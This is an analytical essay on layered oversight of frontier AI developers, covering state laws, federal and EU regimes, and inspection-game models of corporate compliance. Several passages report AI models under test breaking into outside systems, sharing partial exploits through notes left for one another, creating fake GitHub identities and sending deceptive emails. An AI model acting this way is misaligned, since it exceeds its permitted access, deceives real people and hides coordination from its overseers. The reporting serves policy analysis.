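# Layered Oversight of Frontier AI Developers: Incentives to Comply, Lobby or Defect

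## Who oversees a frontier AI developer, and what the developer can do about it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, explain a contract and plan an experiment without separate training for each task. In the United States, the term usually covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Laws define the term differently, by the computing power used to train a model or by the company's revenue. Layered oversight means that several bodies with separate powers supervise one such company, from inside and outside it and at several levels of government.

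Most of the layers are very new. California enacted its frontier law in September 2025, and New York followed in December. Four more developments came in 2026: a federal order on testing models before release (June), an Illinois law (July), the start of enforcement in the European Union (August) and an accord between the president and six companies (September). That year, developers also disclosed several incidents in which models under test got into other organisations' computers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported four such cases at Anthropic, along with disclosures from Meta and OpenAI.

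An overseer's strength is limited by what it can find out and how it can respond, and the layers of oversight differ greatly in both.

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can impose | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team and board | Everything the company records, including unreleased models | A halt to training or release | Varies by company |
| Outside auditors and evaluators | Whatever the company gives them access to | An unfavourable report | Mostly voluntary |
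| California (SB 53) | Safety frameworks, risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblowers' evidence | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Similar filings, with incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Similar filings, plus the results of a yearly audit | The duty to hire an independent auditor | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
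| Federal pre-release review | The model itself, for up to 30 days | Nothing under the order | Voluntary; terms unpublished |
| White House accord | Progress towards agreed dates | Nothing in law | First dates fall on 31 December 2026 |
| European Commission | Documents and the model itself | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | Can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
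| Courts | Documents and testimony they compel | Damages and orders | Case by case, usually after the harm |
| Press and watchdog groups | Public filings, leaks, released models | Bad publicity | Continuous |

### Inside the company

A developer's own staff see the training runs, the logs and the models that nobody outside has heard of yet. In August 2026, two OpenAI researchers described at a security conference how the company's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) relays their account in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. In early May, agents evaluating an unreleased model had started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and the notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partial exploits. Somebody at OpenAI could have found those notes, but no state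 official or auditor reading published documents could have.

The company can also act faster than anyone else. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press). No outside body in the United States has a standing power to halt a rollout on safety grounds.

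A safety team works for the managers whose launches it may want to delay, and outsiders mostly learn about the launches it failed to delay. The usual remedy is a committee of independent directors, who sit above the managers and can hear from the safety team without the managers present. Since 2024, OpenAI's board has had a committee that can delay a launch. But directors rely on staff for information, and they must also consider shareholders.

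### Outside auditors and evaluators

A third-party auditor is an outside body that checks a company's claims and reports on them, while an evaluator tests the model. The jobs overlap, and people often use the words interchangeably, but a company can pass an audit and fail an evaluation. It may follow its own safety procedure exactly and still release a dangerous model because the procedure was poor.

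The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Nolan, the models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub, manipulated real maintainers of software projects and sent deceptive emails. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, and it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. The result is therefore useful evidence of how the models behave with fewer safeguards, but not of what an ordinary customer would encounter.

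The institute could publish this finding, but it could not fine anyone. Outside evaluators are normally in this position, and their influence depends on what the readers of their reports do.

### Three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the only one of the three state laws already in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

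The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, and to update it every year. The developer must also send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers (ZwillGen, 2025). The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

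The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists three grounds for penalizing a developer: failing to publish or send a required document, making a statement that the law forbids, and failing to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.005% of a year's revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up, but it would take a great many to become a significant expense for a company of that size.

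SB 53 specifies the topics a developer's framework must address but leaves most of the substance to the developer, so the company largely writes the rule that binds it.

This was a deliberate choice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. Detailed rules written now may entrench methods that stop working within a year, but serious harm may occur while legislators wait for better evidence. Companies also hold most of the relevant expertise. Legislators therefore trust them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. The disclosures then inform the next round of law.

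The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on its second half. California checks developers mainly through documents, incident reports and whistleblowers, and SB 53 gives the state no general right to inspect and test a model. Ziosi concedes part of this, writing that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. One of the report's writers has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another to Anthropic, which has to file them. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the pool of people who understand this law is small.

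New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally more demanding, but after amendments it closely follows California's law, with a few differences that favour the regulator. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A dedicated office inside the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and a repeat violation can cost them up to $3 million. The legislature had also passed a requirement for independent audits. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), that requirement was dropped during months of negotiation that industry heavily influenced.

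Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The act requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). No other US jurisdiction required this at the time, though California has since legislated on audits too. The thresholds match California's, at 10²⁶ operations (Thompson Coburn, *Illinois’s New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026) and $500 million in revenue (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

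Under Illinois's frontier AI safety law, disclosure to the state and protection for whistleblowers begin on 1 January 2027. The safety framework and audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks only whether the company follows its own published standards.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three statutes appear to be intentionally coordinated, with transparency from California, incident reporting and an oversight office from New York, and audits from Illinois. Federal law on the same subject could still displace all three through preemption.

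### Washington's voluntary layers

The federal government has taken a different approach. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs officials to build a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it does, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", who get it before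 everyone else.

The order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might never qualify. The order also states that it must not be read as authorising any mandatory licence or permit, and a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule.

In August officials presented the resulting framework to the leading companies and decided not to publish it. Nolan's sources said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, and excludes models whose weights anyone can download, but neither state-of-the-art capabilities nor national security risks are clearly defined. Submitted models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on access even for the developer's own employees. If those limits hold in practice, they would affect a company's private use of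 a model it has not yet released, which most oversight misses.

Participation is voluntary on paper, but in the month the president signed the order, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls effectively took both off the market until the company had worked with officials to strengthen their security (Forlini, 2026). Forlini also noted that OpenAI worked closely with the government before launching GPT-5.6 the following month. Developers deciding whether to volunteer in the summer of 2026 had therefore just seen the government effectively take models off the market without a licensing law.

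The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came next, on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) Trump signed it with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk, who founded xAI. The two-page text commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four things, which Mascellino sets out in the most detail:

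- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives all these reports and makes sure the fixes happen.

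This is a small example of layered oversight, and nearly all the overseers are inside the firm or paid by it. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues observed that the companies were already doing some of this or had previously promised to.

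The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the president's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the resulting deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording on the board review is softer. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" hold a committee meeting by the same January date. Neither the accord nor the new deadlines specify when an auditor must finish or who will read the result.

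The task force is the closest thing the accord has to a supervisor. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is among its leaders. It adopted its charter on 15 October, and *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders have already warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". One of them is to build a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. The warning therefore has no stated penalty, and companies have to guess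 how much of it the task force would enforce.

### Brussels

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever its headquarters are. All providers must provide basic documentation. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

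These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test the model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, six hundred times California's maximum for a single violation. On paper, no other outside layer has comparable powers. But the enforcement power is four months old, and compliance has a voluntary element. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only in part.

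### Courts, reporters and watchdogs

Courts act only after someone suffers a harm or a prosecutor alleges a breach, and a case may last longer than the model stays on sale. But a court can force a company to hand over emails and make its executives testify under oath, which goes further than anything SB 53 gives a state agency. Suits against developers are already under way.

Reporters and watchdog groups have no powers, but they still matter a good deal. The news site Semafor published the accord's deadlines some hours before the White House released them. Watchdogs have accused developers of breaking their own safety frameworks. They could do so only because the frameworks were public, so the unpublished federal framework annoyed them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that "it doesn't work" if only the companies know what is in the rulebook.

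Publicity hurts a developer more when people are already worried. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, about 73% of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

### The dispute over layers

Supporters of layered oversight point out that every overseer has a blind spot. An internal team knows the most but is the least independent. A state agency is independent but mainly sees paperwork, while an evaluator sees the model for a few weeks and knows little about how the company uses it. With several overseers, one may catch what another missed. Layers also protect against political change, since oversight by Illinois or the EU would continue if the federal government lost interest. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety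 Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* presents state legislation as an emerging de facto national framework with broad support, as in Illinois, where the House passed its bill unanimously.

Critics fall into at least two groups, one of which thinks there is too much oversight. US states have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, by the GW Regulatory Studies Center's count. Few of those concern frontier models, but a developer's lawyers have to read them all. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the closed-door federal review was becoming a "de facto licensing regime", more arbitrary and burdensome than the previous administration's approach. Smaller developers fear that customers will gradually move to models the federal government has reviewed.

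Others think the layers are too weak to be worth much. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. On this view, voluntary promises may do harm, because they look like oversight and reduce the pressure on legislators to act. The accord lends this worry some support, since a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and nobody has said what the auditor must examine.

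Additional layers of oversight can also make it easier to shift blame. In August 2026 the public learned that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. Irregular, an outside firm involved in the evaluation, had misconfigured the test environment, which gave the model internet access it should not have had. The additional layer was therefore part of the cause. Meta and Irregular can each blame the other, and adding a state agency and a board committee would give them two more bodies to blame.

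The supporters' argument is strongest when overseers look at different evidence, but in much of the American structure they don't. California, New York, Illinois and the accord's board committees all work largely from what the developer writes about itself, so a false or careless account could get past all of them. The federal review, the European Commission and outside evaluators can examine the model directly, but of the three, only the Commission can require the developer to give it access.

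### Comply, defect or lobby

A developer can respond to any of these rules in three broad ways. It can comply, which means doing what a rule or commitment requires in substance and not only on paper. It can defect, which means breaking the rule or commitment, openly or secretly, for private gain. Or it can lobby, which means spending money or effort to change the rule, its enforcement or the people who decide on it. A developer can do all three at once with different rules, and plenty of conduct falls between complying and defecting because it meets the wording of a rule but not its purpose.

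A developer can lobby for oversight as well as against it. Anthropic supported SB 53 in the legislature, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. But lobbying often aims to weaken rules, and it can succeed. A May draft of the federal order gave the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed version has 30, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

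Game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, offers a way to think about which option a company will choose. A party's payoff is its gains minus its losses, given its own choice and everyone else's. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice, though the outcome need not be good.

Suppose a rule requires a safety test that costs the developer $10 million to do properly. The state agency can read the developer's filing, which costs it next to nothing, or spend $2 million checking the work. If the developer skipped the test and the agency checks, the agency finds out and fines the developer $1 million, California's maximum for one violation. The agency also gains the knowledge that the model is untested, which is worth $5 million to the public. Lobbying costs the developer $3 million and has an even chance of replacing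 the test with one that costs $2 million. If lobbying fails, the developer does the full test, so lobbying and testing together cost an average of 3 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = $9 million. All the numbers except the fine are invented. Each cell gives the developer's payoff and then the agency's, in millions of dollars.

| | Agency reads the filing | Agency checks the work |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | −10, 0 | −10, −2 |
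| Developer defects | 0, 0 | −1, 3 |
| Developer lobbies | −9, 0 | −9, −2 |

Defecting is the developer's best choice whatever the agency does. Knowing that, the agency does best to check, because checking gives it a payoff of 3 rather than 0. In equilibrium, the developer skips the test, the agency catches it, and the developer pays $1 million and keeps the other $9 million. Both would do the same next year, because the fine is less than the developer gains by skipping the test. This outcome doesn't require either side to be lazy or fooled.

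Real companies care about more than this table includes. Some of their staff believe in the tests, customers may leave after a scandal, and the export controls of June 2026 hurt Anthropic in a way no state fine could. Suppose that getting caught costs the developer $40 million once all of that is counted, and that the agency checks every time. Defecting is now a terrible option, but the developer still doesn't comply, because lobbying costs $9 million and complying costs $10 million. A heavier penalty can therefore move a developer from defecting to lobbying instead of to complying. With these costs, lobbying beats complying whenever its chance of success is above 37.5%.

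An agency with a budget will not check every time. If the developer has stopped defecting, the agency spends $2 million on a check that finds nothing, so it goes back to reading filings. Defecting then costs the developer nothing again, and checking becomes worthwhile again. With a $40 million loss, no cell in the table is an equilibrium, because in each one at least one party would rather have chosen differently.

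## When complying costs less than being caught

When an agency checks only some filings, a developer can gamble on not being caught. Suppose for now that the developer treats the agency's habits as fixed, as a driver treats the number of speed cameras on a road. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) argued that people break the law when the expected benefit, allowing for the chance of punishment, exceeds what they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Lawbreakers need no special motives, because their costs and benefits favour the offence. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary.

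Let g be a company's gain from a violation, p the probability that a regulator detects and punishes the violation, and F the size of the penalty. The expected penalty is p × F, and a company that cares only about its average profit complies when this is at least g.

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion could gain $20 million by skipping some required safety work and releasing a model a little earlier. Both figures are illustrative, but the legal maximums in the table are real.

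| Fine the developer expects if caught | Lowest detection probability that deters it |
|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum per violation) | None |
| $3 million (New York's maximum for a later violation) | None |
| $30 million (2% of the EU maximum) | 67% |
| $150 million (10% of the EU maximum) | 13% |
| $1.5 billion (the EU maximum, 3% of turnover) | 1.3% |

California's fine cannot deter this violation even if the state catches it every time, because the developer pays $1 million and keeps $19 million. Even with certain detection, the state would have to prove 20 separate violations to cancel the gain. At the EU's maximum fine, about a one in 75 chance of being caught is enough to cancel it. The gap between the two fines is wider for the biggest companies. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts 3% of turnover for Alphabet, Google's parent company,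 at more than €9 billion.

The middle rows matter more than the last one, though. A regulator may reserve the maximum fine for the worst offender, so a developer's lawyers will estimate the fine their client would actually face. If they expect a tenth of the maximum, the detection probability has to be ten times higher to deter the same violation. F also includes losses other than fines, since a developer that gets caught may lose customers or a government contract. Those losses may be the only reason California's law deters any violation worth $20 million to the developer.

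Experience suggests that doubling the probability of detection deters more than doubling the fine, although the formula treats them as equivalent. Becker noted that people who have worked in courts commonly think the probability matters more, and that none of the prominent theories explained why. *Economics of Criminal Behaviour*, a survey of statistical studies, concludes that most of them find a deterrent effect from the probability of punishment and, to a lesser degree, from its severity. Those studies mostly concern crimes by individuals, and a company with a legal department may calculate more carefully than an individual would. But managers decide on behalf of companies, and a manager who expects to move on in three years may not give much weight to a 1.3% chance of a fine that would arrive in five. The formula is least reliable when the fine is very large and the chance of detection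 is very small.

### The regulator responds

The larger problem with the speed-camera picture is that regulators react to what companies do. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls treating an opponent as part of nature the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". The chance of meeting a police patrol changes when people start speeding, because the police have their own reasons for choosing which roads to patrol, whereas the chance of rain doesn't depend on whether people carry umbrellas.

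The alternative is an inspection game, in which a firm decides whether to violate a rule while a regulator decides whether to pay for an inspection. An inspection costs the regulator k, and catching a violation is worth v to it. In this game, an inspection always finds a violation if there is one. Each cell below gives the firm's payoff and then the regulator's, relative to the case where the firm complies and the regulator doesn't inspect.

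| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Firm violates | g − F, v − k | g, 0 |
| Firm complies | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

If F is greater than g and v is greater than k, a firm does better to comply when it will be inspected, and a regulator does better to inspect when the firm is violating. No cell of the table is then an equilibrium, for the same reason as in the earlier example with a $40 million loss. In equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing strategy.

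A firm that violates gains g for certain and loses F with probability q, the inspection rate, so its average payoff is g − qF. Its average payoff from complying is 0. The firm is indifferent between violating and complying when g − qF = 0, or **q = g/F**.

If violations occur at rate r, a regulator that inspects spends k and gains v with probability r, for an expected payoff of rv − k. A regulator that does not inspect gets 0, so it is indifferent between the two when **r = k/v**.

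The inspection rate depends on the fine but the violation rate does not, so, as Tsebelis concluded, raising the fine reduces inspections and leaves violations unchanged. In the earlier example, a developer gains $10 million by skipping a safety test, and catching an untested model is worth $5 million to the agency.

| Developer's loss if caught | Cost of an inspection | Agency inspects | Developer violates |
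|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $2 million | 25% of the time | 40% of the time |
| $80 million | $2 million | 12.5% | 40% |
| $400 million | $2 million | 2.5% | 40% |
| $40 million | $1 million | 25% | 20% |

A higher fine would probably make developers behave at first. But after inspectors had found nothing for a while, their managers would move them to other work, and developers would notice and go back to skipping tests. The tenfold fine cuts average spending on inspections from $500,000 to $50,000 per developer, but it doesn't improve safety. Tsebelis finds that rewards for good behaviour don't improve it either. Changing the regulator's payoffs does reduce violations, whether by making inspections cheaper, as in the last row, or by making a catch more valuable to the agency.

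If the developer can also lobby for an easier test, at the earlier average cost of $9 million, lobbying replaces complying. With a $40 million loss, the developer skips the test 40% of the time and lobbies the other 60%, while the agency inspects 22.5% of the time.

Tsebelis applies the result to regulated industries in general and says that most of the time neither side has a fixed best choice, which seems too strong for AI developers in the United States. The result holds only when the fine exceeds the gain from violating. With a $1 million fine and a $20 million gain, the developer violates every time whatever the state does, and the ordinary view of fines is correct. Raising California's maximum to $10 million would change nothing, but raising it above $20 million would cut the violation rate from 100% to k/v. Increases beyond that point would not reduce violations further.

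The evidence for the theory is indirect. Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. Research that weak doesn't lend much support to the theory either. The later survey found that severity has some effect, but a smaller one than detection. That result is closer to Tsebelis's prediction than to a formula that weights the two equally.

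### Inspecting when there is nothing to find

Tsebelis observes that if the police patrol even slightly more often than the equilibrium rate, the public stops speeding altogether. He dismisses this outcome as unstable because the police would then want to relax. But a regulator that could commit to not relaxing would get full compliance.

With the $40 million loss, keeping the promise means inspecting 26% of the time, just above the equilibrium rate of 25%. The agency spends an average of $520,000 per developer, and the developer always runs the test. If every untested release did $50 million of harm on average, and inspections came too late to prevent it, an agency that made no promise would allow an average of $20 million of harm per developer to save $20,000 on inspections. Heavy fines also become useful again, because the agency can keep its promise with fewer inspections. At a $400 million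 loss, inspecting 2.6% of the time is enough and costs an average of $52,000 per developer.

Inspecting at the promised rate looks wasteful, because an inspector who deters everyone finds no violations year after year. A legislature looking for savings will see an office with no results. An agency that measures its success by the violations it catches may not even want full deterrence. So a regulator needs more than good intentions to keep to that rate, such as an inspection schedule written into law, a budget it can't spend on anything else, or a higher authority that checks its inspection numbers.

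Under American air-pollution law, state agencies carry out much of the enforcement and must maintain a minimum level of it. Where a state falls short, regional offices of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) conduct inspections or issue sanctions. No American law on frontier AI requires a state agency to maintain a minimum inspection rate. Illinois comes closest by requiring a yearly audit, so nobody has to decide each year whether one is worth doing.

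### Penalties that grow

A regulator can also save its effort for firms that have already given it trouble. Ian Ayres, a law professor and economist, and the criminologist John Braithwaite made the best-known case for this in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if a firm doesn't respond. They pictured these measures as a pyramid, with advice and warning letters at the wide base, then civil fines and criminal penalties, and the loss of the firm's licence at the tip. Most cases never go beyond the base, but firms take a warning letter seriously because they know harsher penalties can follow.

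Graduated enforcement suits a regulator that can't tell honest mistakes from deliberate violations, or that doesn't know what compliance costs each firm. Firms that can fix a problem cheaply will do so at the first warning, and those with higher costs will hold out until the penalties rise.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) tested the idea on the enforcement of US air-pollution law. The EPA classifies each industrial plant as in compliance, a regular violator or a "high priority violator", a label for serious or repeated violations. To lose the high priority label, a plant must resolve every outstanding violation, including minor ones.

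One example is a Texas oil refinery with a record of minor releases. In 2011 somebody closed a valve that should have stayed open, pressure built up in a pipeline, and benzene and other compounds leaked out. The refinery became a high priority violator. When it had another minor release in 2012, much like the earlier ones, the fine was double what it would have been without that status. Regulators kept up the pressure until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control, and in 2013 it returned to ordinary scrutiny.

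The data cover 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013, with one observation per plant per quarter. Blundell and colleagues give the averages by group in a 2018 working paper.

| Status of plant | Chance of inspection in a quarter | Average fine per quarter | Chance of investing in pollution control in a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | Not counted |
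| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 4.9% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 17.5% |

These averages don't prove that escalation works, since the worst plants would attract more inspections and bigger fines under almost any system. To isolate the effect of escalation, the researchers built a model in which each plant weighs the cost of investing against the inspections, fines and labels it expects, and estimated how costly each was from plants' behavior. In the working paper, the high priority label alone was equivalent to a $10,900 fine every quarter for the average plant. For 96% of plants, investing was equivalent to a fine of between $218,000 and $450,000. No single quarter's penalties come near that, so a plant invests because it expects the penalties to continue until it invests.

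They then simulated the same plants with fines that no longer rose for repeat offenders. In the published version, pollution damage increases by 164% if total fines stay the same. Keeping damage at its original level would take 519% more in fines. In the working paper, they also simulated fines that rose more steeply than the real ones and found little further benefit.

That is strong support for escalation, but the simulated regulator always follows its rules. The study therefore measures how plants respond to escalation when the regulator keeps its word, and doesn't test whether it would. Blundell and colleagues make this assumption explicit in a small two-period example in their appendix, where the regulator commits in advance by announcing that it will fine only plants that had a violation and failed to invest in fixing it. Every plant it targets invests, and none pays a fine. The scheme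 would fail if plants doubted the announcement. The EPA did change its real policy in 2014, when it narrowed the criteria for the high priority label and abolished a watch list of the slowest offenders, which reporters had obtained and published.

California could also copy how the EPA calculates fines. The EPA considers the seriousness of the violation and the money the plant saved by committing it, so the fine grows with the gain. California's fines depend on severity and are capped at $1 million. New York's penalties rise for repeat violations, but a $3 million fine for a second violation would do little to deter a developer that gained $20 million from its first.

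The European Union has something closer to a pyramid. According to Christoph, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can first demand documents, then evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary, and finally order the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Before an evaluation or an order, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make promises the company offers there legally binding. Fines back all of these powers. Companies that sign the code of practice can expect more trust and fewer requests for information than those that don't, much as the EPA inspects some plants more than others.

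Air pollution mostly does its damage gradually, so a regulator can be lenient about a plant's first leak and learn from it how the plant behaves. An AI developer's first serious violation might be releasing a model that helps someone make a weapon, and if people have already downloaded the model, no later penalty can bring it back. The EPA could also watch more than 100,000 plants over 27 quarters, while a frontier developer may release only a few major models a year. Escalating penalties therefore look better suited to late reports, incomplete documents and sloppy tests than to the disasters those documents and tests are meant to prevent.

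### One fine and its neighbours

Becker's p is a firm's own estimate of its chance of being caught, which it can base partly on what happens to other firms.

Shimshack and Ward, in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005), measured how fines affected water pollution violations at American pulp and paper mills. They separated the effect on the fined mill from the effect on other mills in the same state. One additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year, and the other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Earlier studies had looked only at the fined plant, so they missed most of the effect.

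Most mills in this industry already complied, so the reduction is from a low base. If 2% of mills are in violation in a typical month, cutting that by two-thirds leaves about 0.7%. Shimshack and Ward attribute the reduction to the regulator's reputation. A mill that sees its neighbour fined concludes that the regulator is willing to issue fines, and thinks it more likely that it will be fined too. They infer that a fairly small increase in enforcement could bring a surprisingly large improvement in water quality.

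Reputation also partly answers Tsebelis's argument. A regulator that relaxes after a quiet year saves money on inspections but loses the reputation that kept other firms compliant. When one fine influences dozens of firms, catching a violation is worth far more to the regulator than the single case, so v is large and k/v is small.

A regulator's reputation for enforcement should influence frontier developers, because there are only a few of them, they hire from one another, and their lawyers will closely read the first decision against any of them. The Commission's experience with social media supports this. By Christoph's account, it opened formal proceedings against X within months of gaining powers under the Digital Services Act. None of the early cases produced a fine in the first year, but platforms that might have treated the law as a formality took it more seriously once the requests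 and preliminary findings began. Reputation can also work against a regulator. If widely known violations continued for a long time without fines, every developer would conclude that the expected penalty is close to zero.

A firm's size may also affect how it responds to enforcement. In *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, Gray and Shadbegian (2005) studied paper mills in the 1980s and found that mills owned by larger firms were less sensitive to inspections and more sensitive to other enforcement actions. They found the expected link between enforcement and compliance only after accounting for how plants' behavior affects enforcement. If AI developers resemble these larger firms, inspections and questionnaires will influence them less than formal action does.

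### Who would find out?

All these models treat detection as a number. For a paper mill, regulators can get that number by measuring what comes out of a pipe. A skipped safety test leaves nothing comparable to measure, and the developer may be the only one who knows the test was supposed to happen.

If inspections sometimes miss violations, the regulator has to inspect more often for the same deterrent effect. If a developer gains $10 million from a violation and loses $40 million when caught, the regulator has to inspect 25% of the time when inspections always find the violation, and 50% of the time when they find it half the time. If they find it less than 25% of the time, even constant inspection fails to deter. Inspectors who know what to look for therefore let the regulator deter violations with fewer inspections.

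The EU's AI Office has few people to enforce the AI Act. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's powers began. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in that unit and the compliance unit together, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027 and support from a panel of 60 independent experts. Christoph cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted 200 in the compliance and safety units alone. It also reports that the UK's AI institute started with more than twice the office's budget and had hired at least two of the office's staff.

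If a thorough evaluation takes five people three months, a unit of 36 could complete about 28 a year if it did nothing else. That would cover the major releases of every frontier developer, and seems ample for a detection threshold of 1.3%, but the unit also has to read documents, negotiate with companies and prepare cases that will survive a challenge in court. A developer with a $50 billion turnover can put more lawyers on one case than the unit has staff. Each inspection also takes up a large share of a small office's capacity, since five people examining one model cannot examine another at the same time. In the inspection game, this is a larger k, which leads to more violations. Staffing probably limits the size of the fine a developer expects at least as much as it limits the chance of detection. The office did begin quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's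 first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect.

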